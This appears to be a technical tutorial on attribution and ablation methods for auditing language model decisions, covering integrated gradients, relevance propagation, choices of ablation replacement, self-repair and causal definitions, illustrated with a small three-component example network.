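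The proof also assumes that each component can vary independently of the others. A, B and C can, but S depends on A and B, so an auditor who also scored S would count the same 4 units twice.

Some versions for internal components avoid setting each component directly. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses one for comparison that moves the model's input along the line and multiplies each component's overall change by its average gradient. These scores may not be complete, because a component's output may not move in a straight line when the input does. For example, suppose an input x rises from 0 to 1, a component outputs x², and the margin is the square of that output. The component's output and the margin both rise by 1, but the average gradient is 2/3, so the component's score is only 0.67. Conductance, a 2018 method, fixes this by weighting the gradient at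 each step by how far the component's output moves in that step.

### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues defend integrated gradients with axioms, properties they think any attribution should have. The sensitivity axiom requires a non-zero score for a component if the actual run and the reference differ only in that component and their outputs differ. The plain gradient violates this. If only A changes, from 0 to 1, the margin rises from 1 to 3, yet A's gradient at the actual run is 0. The axiom also requires a score of zero for any component that the output never depends on.

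Linearity requires that if an output is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of their attributions. A component's contribution to the margin therefore equals its contribution to the chosen logit minus its contribution to the alternative's logit.

Implementation invariance requires a method to give the same attributions for any two networks that produce the same output for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that training could end with either of two sets of parameters that compute the same function, and the explanation shouldn't depend on which. When the attributions are for components instead of inputs, the axiom applies to the calculation that comes after those components. Gradients and integrated gradients both satisfy it.

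The axioms allow paths other than the straight line. Any path from the reference to the actual values gives complete contributions, but different paths divide the total differently. If A rises to its full value first, it gets all 4 units that pass through S and B gets none. If B rises first, each gets 2. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight line because it is simple and gives equal credit to interchangeable components with equal values. They also consider min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs, as x₁ rises from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while averaging over the two orders of raising the inputs gives each half. They acknowledge that the choice between these answers seems somewhat subjective.

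They had also claimed that only path methods satisfy the axioms. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the proof doesn't apply to neural networks. It relied on a cost-sharing theorem, which assumes that extra demand never lowers a project's cost and that nobody pays a negative share. Neural networks have no such restriction, and in the small network C lowers the margin. Lundstrom and colleagues add another axiom, which restores the result for averages over paths on which no input reverses direction. This axiom forbids negative scores when the output never falls as the inputs move from the reference to their actual values. They also point to other practical path methods that satisfy all the original axioms. An auditor who cites the axioms in support of integrated gradients is therefore still relying on a choice of path.

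The choice of reference can matter even more. Suppose the references for A and B are both 0.5, perhaps because those are their average outputs. A + B then starts the path already at the cap, and A's contribution falls from 2.67 to 0. B's is also 0, because its output equals its reference. Lundstrom and colleagues describe the same problem in images. With an all-black reference, the black pixels of a blackbird get a contribution of 0, even if the network used them to recognise the bird.

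### Editing the backward pass

Integrated gradients needs many passes because it samples the slope at many points. Another family of methods needs only one because it changes how the backward pass handles each nonlinear step. These methods build on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a 2015 method that passes credit back layer by layer in proportion to what each input supplied, as UNPACK does for neurons.

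For an activation function f with one input x, LRP passes all the credit from the output to the input, which amounts to replacing the slope f′(x) with the ratio f(x)/x. The cap in S turns 1.5 into 1, so its ratio is 0.67, although its slope is 0. Multiplying this ratio by 4 and by the outputs of A and B gives the same 2.67 and 1.33 as before, because f(x)/x equals the average slope between 0 and x when f(0) = 0.

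Jafari and colleagues' method, RelP, uses such rules in attribution patching. It multiplies the change in a component's output by a coefficient from the edited backward pass instead of by the ordinary gradient. Besides the rule for activation functions, it treats attention weights and normalisation divisors as constants. Where a layer multiplies two factors that come from the same input, RelP halves the credit, because the product would otherwise be counted twice, once through each factor.

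RelP takes the same amount of computation as attribution patching. On the sentences about two people, its correlation with activation patching for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for the ordinary gradient. RelP did better than attribution patching across the eight models tested, although its advantage was smaller for attention outputs. In a test of verb agreement in a small Pythia model, it selected sets of features about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps.

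Almost all of this evidence comes from one kind of sentence. The rules also implicitly use zero as a reference, since the ratio f(x)/x is the average slope between zero and x, but the change in the component's output may start from another value. If the contrasting prompt sets A to 0.5 while B stays at 0.5, S remains at its cap and the margin doesn't change. The ordinary gradient correctly gives A a score of 0, while RelP's coefficient of 2.67 gives it 1.33. An auditor can't assume the edited rules are always better, so they still need to check the highest scores with activation patching.

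RelP also gives no credit for determining where a head attends, because it freezes the attention weights. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, try to include it. When an attention weight multiplies a value vector, their method gives half the credit to each. It then passes the weights' half back through the softmax:

Rᵢ = zᵢ × (rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ rⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score for position i before the softmax, sᵢ is its attention weight, and rᵢ is the credit that arrived at that weight. The total credit can shrink at this step. Achtibat and colleagues defend the loss by noting that a softmax produces equal weights even when every score is zero, so part of its output doesn't come from any input. But the formula also amounts to a local slope. If one position has nearly all the attention, its sᵢ is close to 1 and almost all the credit arrives there, so the bracket is near 0. Kramár and colleagues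 had to recompute the softmax to handle this kind of saturated attention.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that splitting products in half also makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication, which violates implementation invariance. The product 2 × 3 × 4 is 24 in any order, but the rule gives the factors 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, and 12, 6 and 6 if it computes 2 × (3 × 4). You, Zeng and colleagues built two image classifiers with a simplified form of attention that has no softmax. The two computed the same function but multiplied their matrices in a different order, and the correlation between their AttnLRP scores was only 0.79. Standard attention has a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents the same direct test.

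They then measured how well several methods predict the effect of removing one word at a time, using BERT models trained to classify film reviews. On short reviews, AttnLRP's scores had a correlation of 0.22 with the effects of removal, while a variant that freezes the attention weights, as RelP does, reached 0.52. On longer reviews the two were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. Including the attention weights made the predictions worse on short reviews, mostly because of errors in the middle and later layers, and didn't improve them on longer ones.

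Integrated gradients had correlations of −0.05 and 0.00 in the same tests, even though it satisfies completeness and implementation invariance. The tests cover input words in one older model, and masking a word may produce unusual text. Still, the results are consistent with a 2024 mathematical result, discussed by Arora and colleagues, that complete and linear methods can predict how a model responds to changes no better than guessing. Arora and colleagues' method learns which components to keep by intervening on them during training, and outperformed integrated gradients and AttnLRP on a benchmark for locating important components.

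## Ablation: removing a component and measuring the change

Researchers check gradient estimates against ablation, which actually changes the component. They run the model on an input x, overwrite the component's output c with a replacement value c̃, let everything after it run again, and record how far the margin moves:

effect = M(x) − M(x | do(c = c̃))

The notation do(c = c̃), from the study of causation, means that the experimenter sets c to c̃ instead of letting the network compute it. The ablation score is the total effect with its sign reversed, so a positive score means the component supported the decision. The score includes the effect of any compensating changes in later components.

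In the three-component network, with zero as the replacement, removing A lowers the margin from 3 to 1. Removing B changes nothing, since A reaches the cap without it, and removing C raises the margin to 4. The three effects (2, 0 and −1) add up to 1, although the margin is 3. Removing A and B together lowers the margin by 4, twice the sum of their separate effects. Each number is exact, unlike a gradient estimate, but cannot be read as a share of the margin.

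Some studies measure damage to the whole prediction instead of the margin. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the ablated model's next-token probabilities with the original model's using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise. The ablation loss gap is the average of this divergence over inputs. Since the gap can't be negative, it would count the removal of C as damage, just like the removal of A. An auditor who wants to know whether a component pushed for or against a decision needs the margin.

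### What to put in the component's place

Different replacements can give completely different results. Suppose A's output is 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the other half, while B stays at 0.5 and C at 1, so the margin is either 3 or 1. The table compares five replacements for A, first for a decision where A was 1 and then across all inputs.

| Replacement | Value given to A | Drop in the margin when A was 1 | Average squared change in the margin, all inputs |
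|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Resampled | 0 or 1 at random | 1 on average | 2 |
| Contrasting input | 0 if A was 1, 1 if A was 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Optimal constant | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

Zero ablation shows what happens when the component writes nothing. It removes both the component's information about this input and anything the component writes on every input, such as a constant offset that later layers depend on. Zero would be a natural "off" value in a network trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training. But Li and Janson point out that dropout also encourages components to duplicate each other's functions, which makes behaviour harder to locate.

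How much the results of zero and mean ablation differ depends on the model. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), researchers ablated the 1 percent of units most involved in a grammatical task. In five models, whose average activations were close to zero, the accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. The correlation was only 0.541 in GPT-2, where averages are often far from zero. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zero ablation of five selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B cut performance on school mathematics problems by 40.6 percent, and mean ablation cut it by 36.3 percent. Removing five random heads cut it by 6 percent.

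Mean ablation removes only what varies across the averaging set, so what it removes depends on the choice of set. For example, if a head signals that a name has occurred twice, and every prompt in the set repeats a name, the average still contains that signal. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* averages over contrasting prompts instead, which avoids this problem if those prompts don't repeat a name.

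The mean may also be a value the component never produces, such as A's mean of 0.5. Li and Janson note that the mean would still be the best single guess, by squared error, if everything after the component were linear. In the small network, the cap makes it a poor guess, because S responds to 0.5 exactly as it would to 1. Under mean ablation, A therefore appears to have made no difference to the decision, although zero ablation shows that it did.

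Resampling replaces the component's output with its output on another input drawn at random, which avoids values that never occur. But the copied value carries information about that other input. Li and Janson therefore distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information about the actual input, while spoofing inserts information that is false or conflicts with the information in other components.

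Suppose a model chooses between two labels using a single component. If the model only lost that component's information, it should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead receives its value from an input with the other label, the model becomes certain of the wrong answer and the loss is infinite. An auditor who saw only the second result would overestimate the damage from losing the information.

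Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on a contrasting input, which limits the false information to the difference under study. It works best when the two prompts match token for token except where they are meant to differ. Some tasks don't allow that. Li and Janson give the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and the same sentence with "not" added, which shifts every later word by one position. Patching also leaves in place any information the two prompts share.

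### The optimal constant

Li and Janson propose replacing the component with the constant that does the least damage:

a\* = the value of a that minimises g(a), where g(a) = average over inputs of L(prediction with c set to a, original prediction)

Here L is the loss, usually KL divergence. They show that this gives the lowest loss gap of any total ablation, meaning any method whose replacement value is independent of the input. Zero, mean and resample ablation all qualify. The proof is short. For a replacement A, which may be random, independence allows one to average over the inputs separately for each value that A can take. The loss gap is therefore the average of g(A), and an average can't be lower than the minimum:

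gap under any total ablation = average of g(A) ≥ g(a\*) = gap under optimal ablation

In the small example, the optimal constant of 0.25 gives a margin of 2, halfway between the two actual margins. Li and Janson find such constants in real models by starting from the mean and improving it with gradient descent.

The comparison of methods covered all 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model has to name the person receiving an object.

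| Replacement | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with the contrasting-input gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Contrasting input | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, almost nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation was avoidable without giving the model more information about the input. Li and Janson attribute that excess entirely to spoofing. Using a contrasting input produced the most similar ranking, although the proof doesn't cover this method because it isn't a total ablation.

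Li and Janson also tested circuits, which are sets of components and connections that researchers believe carry out a task. They kept 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections and replaced the rest. The best circuits under optimal ablation had a loss gap 32 percent lower than the best under contrasting inputs, 62 percent lower than under means and 88 percent lower than under resampling. Optimal ablation also made a circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand compare much better with those found by automated search. Under the other replacements, the search could find circuits with fewer connections and 84 to 85 percent lower loss, but under optimal ablation the loss was only 29 percent lower. Li and Janson take this as evidence that the other methods penalise good circuits for spoofing. But fitted constants might also help weak circuits more than strong ones, which would narrow the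 differences in the same way.

Some components always convey definite information, so no constant is neutral for them. The constants may also activate a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use for the task, although Li and Janson think this is unlikely for complex tasks. They also concede that it may be impossible to prove that any one measure of importance is right.

A more important limit for an audit is that the method cannot measure a component's effect on a single input. The constant that does the least damage is then the component's own output, so every component's effect is zero. The method needs a range of inputs, and the result depends on that range. It can support a claim about how much a component matters for a type of task, but someone investigating one incident would first have to decide which other inputs to group with it.

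### States the model never reaches on its own

Any replacement can put later components in a state that no real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this is nearly unavoidable when swapping individual coordinates between states. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Swapping avoids this problem only if the natural states fill a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

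A state that no natural input produces can give the expected answer for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues built a small network with three hidden units, in which a positive total score means class A. They took a state from class B and added the average difference between the two classes. The score rose from 0 to 0.5, as expected if this difference determines the class, but the whole increase came from a hidden unit that is inactive on every natural input. When they moved the altered state back into the range of natural class A states, the unit switched off and the answer no longer changed.

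Li and Janson think that requiring natural states is both too strict and too lenient. It is too strict because neurons in a layer are so closely related that changing almost any one of them creates a combination that never occurs naturally, though this is often harmless. It is too lenient because a fully natural state from the wrong input can still give the model misleading information. Grant and colleagues agree that some departures from natural states are harmless, such as those in directions that don't affect later layers, but they have no general method for identifying them.

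Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts but could respond to interventions. In a pronoun task, common measures of how far an altered state lies from natural ones did worse than chance at identifying which successful interventions relied on a planted pathway. An auditor therefore can't rule out reliance on such a pathway just by showing that the altered state looks normal.

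Their own test restricts each later neuron to the range it shows on natural inputs with the same answer, then measures how much of the margin disappears. This worked well when the planted pathway pushed neurons out of their usual ranges, but much less reliably when only the combination of values was unusual.

When Liu and Chen applied the test to unmodified models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions in GPT-2 and the Pythia models depended on neurons outside their usual ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 percent in one verb-agreement experiment, which used a trained search for a direction that would change the answer and excluded the directions that carried the real signal. Simple replacements in ordinary models therefore seem less risky than optimised ones. Liu and Chen didn't test optimal ablation, but its constants also come from a search for values that produce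 a desired output, so it would be sensible to apply the same check to it.

### Removing from one run, restoring in another

Activation patching can go in two directions. Replacing a component's output in the original run tests whether it is necessary, and restoring it in the contrasting run tests whether it is sufficient. In the small network, with all three components at 0 on the contrasting prompt, the two tests give different scores:

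| Component | Drop when replaced in the original run | Gain when restored in the contrasting run |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 2 |
| C | −1 | −1 |
| Sum of separate effects | 1 | 5 |
| All three changed together | 3 | 3 |

Removing B has no effect because A reaches the cap alone, but restoring only B recovers 2 units. An auditor who reports a patching score must therefore state whether it comes from removing or restoring the component.

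Results in the second direction also depend on how one disrupts the contrasting run. Li and Janson disrupted the subject of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, restored five neighbouring attention layers at a time at the last token, and measured how much of the right answer's lost probability came back. Recovery peaked at 20.2 percent with random noise, but reached 42.6 percent for layers 30 to 34 with an optimal constant. Around layers 15 to 23, average recovery fell from 7.0 percent with noise to 1.7 percent with the constant. The constant therefore concentrated recovery in fewer layers, although that doesn't prove that they are the right ones.

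Two common tests check whether a whole circuit is sufficient. One restores the circuit's original values in the contrasting run, and the other keeps the original run but replaces everything outside the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that these tests aren't equivalent. Restored information can still travel through components outside the circuit in the first test, while in the second, information about the original prompt can reach the output only through the circuit.

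In Oskin's tests, the choice of replacement hardly mattered when removing the highest-scoring components, but it mattered a great deal when keeping only those components and replacing everything else. Replacing the rest with zeros preserved 33 percent of predictions, compared with 5 percent for means and 3 percent for resampled values. Most of what the model writes at a position pushes against the predicted token, so setting the rest to zero removes that opposition and preserves more predictions for a reason unrelated to the circuit. In the small network, keeping A and B but setting C to zero gives a margin of 4, higher than the intact network's 3.

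### How the test changes a circuit's score

Miller and colleagues varied the test used to evaluate a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, which names the person who receives an object, while keeping the circuit itself the same. In the original test, the circuit's discoverers replaced everything outside it with mean activations and recovered 87 percent of the original margin. Researchers call this percentage the circuit's faithfulness.

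Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they ablated connections (edges) instead of whole components (nodes). Replacing a component changes what every later component receives from it, while replacing a connection changes what only one of them receives. When they also followed the token positions specified in the circuit, the median score was well over 100 percent, which is awkward because this version matches the discoverers' hypothesis most closely. Ablating with resampled values gave lower scores than ablating with means, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole components. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores.

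Faithfulness also rose steadily as Miller and colleagues added examples to the averaging set. The discoverers had used about seven per sentence template. The score also depended on whether the margins were averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the average margins gives 85 percent, but averaging the two percentages (75 and 500) gives 288 percent. Averaging the percentages also gave substantially higher scores in the actual data.

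The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. A good average score therefore wouldn't justify using the circuit to explain a single decision.

A sports example from the same paper shows why the scores differ. Pythia-2.8B has to predict whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Replacing all of the model's activity with mean values makes it right about a third of the time, which is the rate expected from chance. If the replacement values come from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the model is never right, because those values point to the other sport. The circuit therefore has to work without information in the first test and overcome wrong information in the second.

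Miller and colleagues confirmed this in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only each token's position, which is the same for every input. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under resampling, which leaves it unchanged. Conmy and colleagues had used zero ablation to define the correct circuit but resampling to search for it, and their three search methods appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both and applied every method to connections, all three found the circuit perfectly. They conclude that defining a task requires specifying the ablation as well as the prompts.

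The choice matters less in some experiments. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, studied an attention head in Pythia-1.4B that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". They measured what share of the head's benefit to the model's predictions came from text that called for such a step:

| Effect measured | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 38.2% | 33% |
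| Indirect | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| Total | 27% | 30% |

Here the choice between direct and indirect effects mattered far more than the choice between means and resampled values. One likely reason is that Gould and colleagues replaced a single head, whereas a circuit test replaces almost the entire model. Oskin's figures fit this explanation, since the choice of replacement value mattered little when removing a small set of components but a lot when keeping only that set. An auditor should therefore be especially careful with claims that a few components are enough on their own.

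### Removing several components at once

Joint ablation can reveal backups that single ablations miss, as it does for B. It also shows that a component's effect depends on which others have already been removed. Removing A first lowers the margin by 2, and then removing B lowers it by another 2. Removing B first leaves the margin unchanged, and then removing A lowers it by 4. Shapley values average a component's effect over all such orders. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since n components have 2ⁿ subsets, or about a billion for 30 components.

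Larger sets don't always have larger effects, either. Li and Janson note that, under every replacement they considered, adding connections to a circuit can make its predictions worse. When Oskin kept only the components traced back from a prediction, the share of predictions preserved rose at first as the kept set grew, then fell. So if a large set fails, a smaller set inside it may still succeed.

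*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) argues that a list of important components needs a stronger test than removing all the others together and checking whether the output changes. Suppose one supposedly unimportant component adds 5 to the margin and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the margin unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it by 5.

The paper divides a model's weights into pieces and sets a stricter condition for them. Removing the unimportant pieces, fully or partly and in any combination, should leave the output unchanged. Since nobody can test every combination, the researchers sample some at random and use gradient ascent to search for the ones that change the output most. An auditor who claims that the rest of a model didn't matter to a decision could run the same kind of search, because a single combination that changes the output would refute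 the claim.

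## When later components make up for the one removed

In the small network, removing B changes nothing because A reaches the cap on its own. In real transformers, later components often change their output when researchers remove an earlier one, and these changes tend to offset part of the effect of the removal. Researchers call this self-repair. Because of it, a component can contribute a lot to an answer and still score low under ablation.

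McGrath and colleagues came across the problem while comparing projection with ablation in their 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They projected the output of every attention and MLP layer at the last position onto the model's top token. They then replaced each output with its values on 15 other prompts and measured the average change in the token's logit.

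Projection gave a larger score than ablation for most prompts and layers, even though ablation ought to give the larger one, since it removes the layer's direct contribution to the output and may also disrupt layers that depend on it. The two scores correlated poorly in all but the late layers.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues removed one layer at a time and projected every later layer's output again. In their examples, one later attention layer contributed much more than before, while the others hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Late MLP layers that had been pushing the top token down also pushed it down less.

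The compensation was often regular. For attention layer 23 of 32, the size of the lost direct effect explained 92 percent of the variation in how much later layers compensated. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit, so a layer that directly adds 1 unit to the answer's logit would score only about 0.3 under ablation. Past layer 13, the compensation was incomplete on average, so ablation scores still give some information about what a layer contributed.

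### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore removed single attention heads from Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training text, and repeated the experiment on other models. They defined self-repair by comparing the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect:

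self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token. On some tokens it was close to zero, and on others it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect and the ablation effect had no clear relation. An auditor therefore can't correct an ablation score by multiplying it by a standard factor, least of all for a single decision.

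Rushing and Nanda are less worried about using ablation to find circuits, which requires only a list of the important components. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they will usually make the list even if ablation greatly underestimates their effects. Borderline components may still be wrongly included or left out, and on some narrow tasks later components may fully compensate for the one removed.

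### Repair by the normalisation step

Some repair happens even when no later component responds. Suppose a head is the last component before the final normalisation step. Write r for the final stream, σ for its divisor and u for the output direction of the correct token, so that the logit is r·u/σ. Replacing the head's output changes the stream by h and the divisor to σ′:

new logit = (r + h)·u / σ′ = (σ/σ′) × (logit + h·u/σ)

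The term h·u/σ is the change in the head's direct effect with the divisor frozen. Subtracting the original logit gives:

change in logit = (σ/σ′ − 1) × logit + (σ/σ′) × change in direct effect

If the removal shortens the residual stream vector, σ/σ′ is greater than 1 and the first term raises a positive logit. For example, with a logit of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2 percent change in the divisor therefore makes up for 0.19 of the 0.5 removed.

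The same formula applies to a margin, because the divisor scales it too. The margin is usually smaller than the logit, so the repair is also smaller. With a margin of 3, the first term adds only 0.06.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that removing a component shortens the residual stream because components often write in similar directions. They checked a head in Pythia-160M on the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 on 91 percent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with resampled values, 99 percent when they used means, and all of them when they used zeros.

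They attribute possibly 30 percent of self-repair to normalisation, but this number is rough. They divided the repair due to normalisation by the head's direct effect on each token, so the result is strictly a share of the direct effect rather than of self-repair. They also limited each token's value to between 0 and 100 percent, because the averages were too extreme to interpret without this limit. An auditor can easily remove this kind of repair altogether by freezing normalisation's divisor during an ablation.

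### Erasure that stops

The late MLP layers in Chinchilla made up for the removed component by subtracting less. In the earlier example, a component adds 10 to the margin and causes a later layer to subtract 8. Removing the component also removes the subtraction, so the formula gives a self-repair of 8.

Rushing and Nanda traced part of this behaviour to small sets of neurons. When they removed one head from Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last MLP layer could make up for at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect. This happened on more than 40 percent of the tokens they selected, but different neurons did it on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16 percent of the selected tokens.

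Erasure also happens in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors neighbouring layers write on ordinary text. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to write a vector partly opposed to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Most of this opposition came from the MLPs. When the researchers scaled up one layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. They did not find this pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, so findings about repair in GPT-2 may not carry over to other families.

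In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that apparent self-repair in general comes from couplings that are active before any ablation. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. They gradually changed each neuron's value on a statement towards its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, rather than deleting the neuron. They called the position between these values λ, with 1 for the original value, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the value on the matching statement.

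A spare part that switches on after a failure should stay flat and then jump. Most of the later units they examined instead followed a straight line between λ = 1 and λ = −1:

contribution to the verdict = constant + γλ

Lines fitted to each unit's contributions at three positions predicted its contributions at two others with a median error of 9 percent of the unit's range. The slope, γ, was reliably different from zero in 68 of the 81 units. It was negative in 52 of those, so they supported the verdict more, or opposed it less, as the original signal weakened.

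This is good evidence that the response is gradual, at least in this one task and among units chosen because they write words related to truth. It is weaker evidence that all repair comes from later components reducing their opposition, because a backup head that contributes a little in the original run and more after a removal also has a negative slope.

The λ scale also shows a problem with deleting a neuron by setting its output to 0. Suppose a neuron outputs 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart. Its neutral value is 2, so an output of 0 corresponds to λ = −2. An auditor who deletes the neuron this way pushes the model further towards "false" than a false statement would.

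### Repair in larger models

Backup, released erasure and normalisation can all contribute to the same result. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated them on sentences in which the model has to name the person receiving an object. They removed heads that copy the right name to the output, and divided the result exactly:

fall in margin = contribution removed − suppression released − extra support from other components − change due to normalisation

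Some heads suppress whichever name the model is about to produce by lowering its score. Removing ten copying heads from GPT-2 XL caused the rest of the network to restore 0.97 units of margin. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and other components for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

They then compared Pythia models of different sizes after removing similar amounts of direct contribution. In further runs, they held some of the responding heads at their original outputs to prevent the repair.

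| Model | Contribution removed | Fall in margin | Fall with backup heads held | Fall with backup and suppressing heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

Ablation alone makes the copying heads in the smallest model look slightly harmful, because the margin rises when they are removed. Preventing later components from responding to the removal reveals almost all of the heads' contribution. In the 12-billion-parameter model, about two thirds of the loss from removing the heads reaches the output even when later components can respond.

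Gupta and colleagues trace part of this difference to suppression. The suppressing heads subtract about 1.1 units from the margin in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so removing the copying heads can undo less suppression there. The backup heads still respond in the largest model, but the response is spread over many more heads. Some of their changes may cancel out, though the researchers haven't tested that explanation.

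Holding heads fixed is also an imperfect correction. In the two larger models, the margin fell by more than the contribution removed, partly because the held heads also affect later components. The trend suggesting that ablation is less misleading in larger models comes from one task and older open models. None of these 2026 studies tested a current frontier model.

### Finding a backup

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines the same task in GPT-2 small, where earlier researchers had identified three main copying heads and eight backups. Removing the three main heads lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.57, which confirms that their response had been preserving it. Removing the main heads and the backups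 together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Gong and colleagues also prove that a backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact model. Suppose the small network had an extra component D, which output 0.5 like B but was connected to nothing. Both B and D would have a gradient of 0, and removing either from the intact model would change nothing. After A is gone, removing B would lower the margin by 2, while removing D would still have no effect.

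Their method tests for this difference by measuring the effect of removing each candidate, first with the main heads intact and then with them removed. It ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. They scored the ranking by the chance that it places a random backup above a random other head, which is 0.5 for guessing. Their method reached 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. Integrated gradients can distinguish B from D because it measures slopes at points away from the actual run, but a version of it reached only 0.58 in GPT-2 small.

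The method needs a list of main components to start from. It also predicted repair less well elsewhere, with an average rank correlation of only 0.12 between its scores and the repair each head carried out across 12 further tests. An auditor could use it to search for backups to a component already under suspicion, but finding none is weak evidence that none exist.

### Backup causes and the "but for" test

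Ablation tests whether an outcome would have occurred without a particular event, as lawyers do with the "but-for" test. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives a well-known case in which this test fails. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Her throw was the cause, but the test doesn't identify it as one because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later.

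Philosophers call this preemption, because Suzy's throw prevents Billy's from having its effect. In overdetermination, two causes act together and either alone would have been enough, as when lightning and a dropped match both set fire to a forest.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, in which one cause produces an effect that a backup would otherwise have produced. Ablation finds the first cause only if the backup is incomplete, although Mueller expects it to find the first cause and miss the backup. In GPT-2 small, removing the three main heads together reduced the margin by only 11 percent, and a perfect backup would have left it unchanged.

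Mueller knew of no confirmed case of overdetermination in large language models, where parallel components usually add to each other's effects. The small network does contain a case if we are explaining only why the margin is positive. The margin is 1 without A and 3 without B, so removing either one alone leaves the model's choice unchanged. Removing both makes the margin −1, which reverses the choice.

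Halpern solves this by holding some of the other facts fixed. In his definition, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if both occurred and, with some set of other variables held at their actual values, changing the event would have prevented the outcome. The cause must also contain nothing unnecessary. Suzy's throw was a cause because, if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle would not have broken without her throw. There is no fact we could hold fixed that would make Billy's throw a cause.

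This definition counts A and B together as the cause and each as part of it. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists other definitions, under which a cause is a necessary member of a set that is enough to produce the outcome. Under those definitions, A and B are each causes, since either keeps the margin positive without the other.

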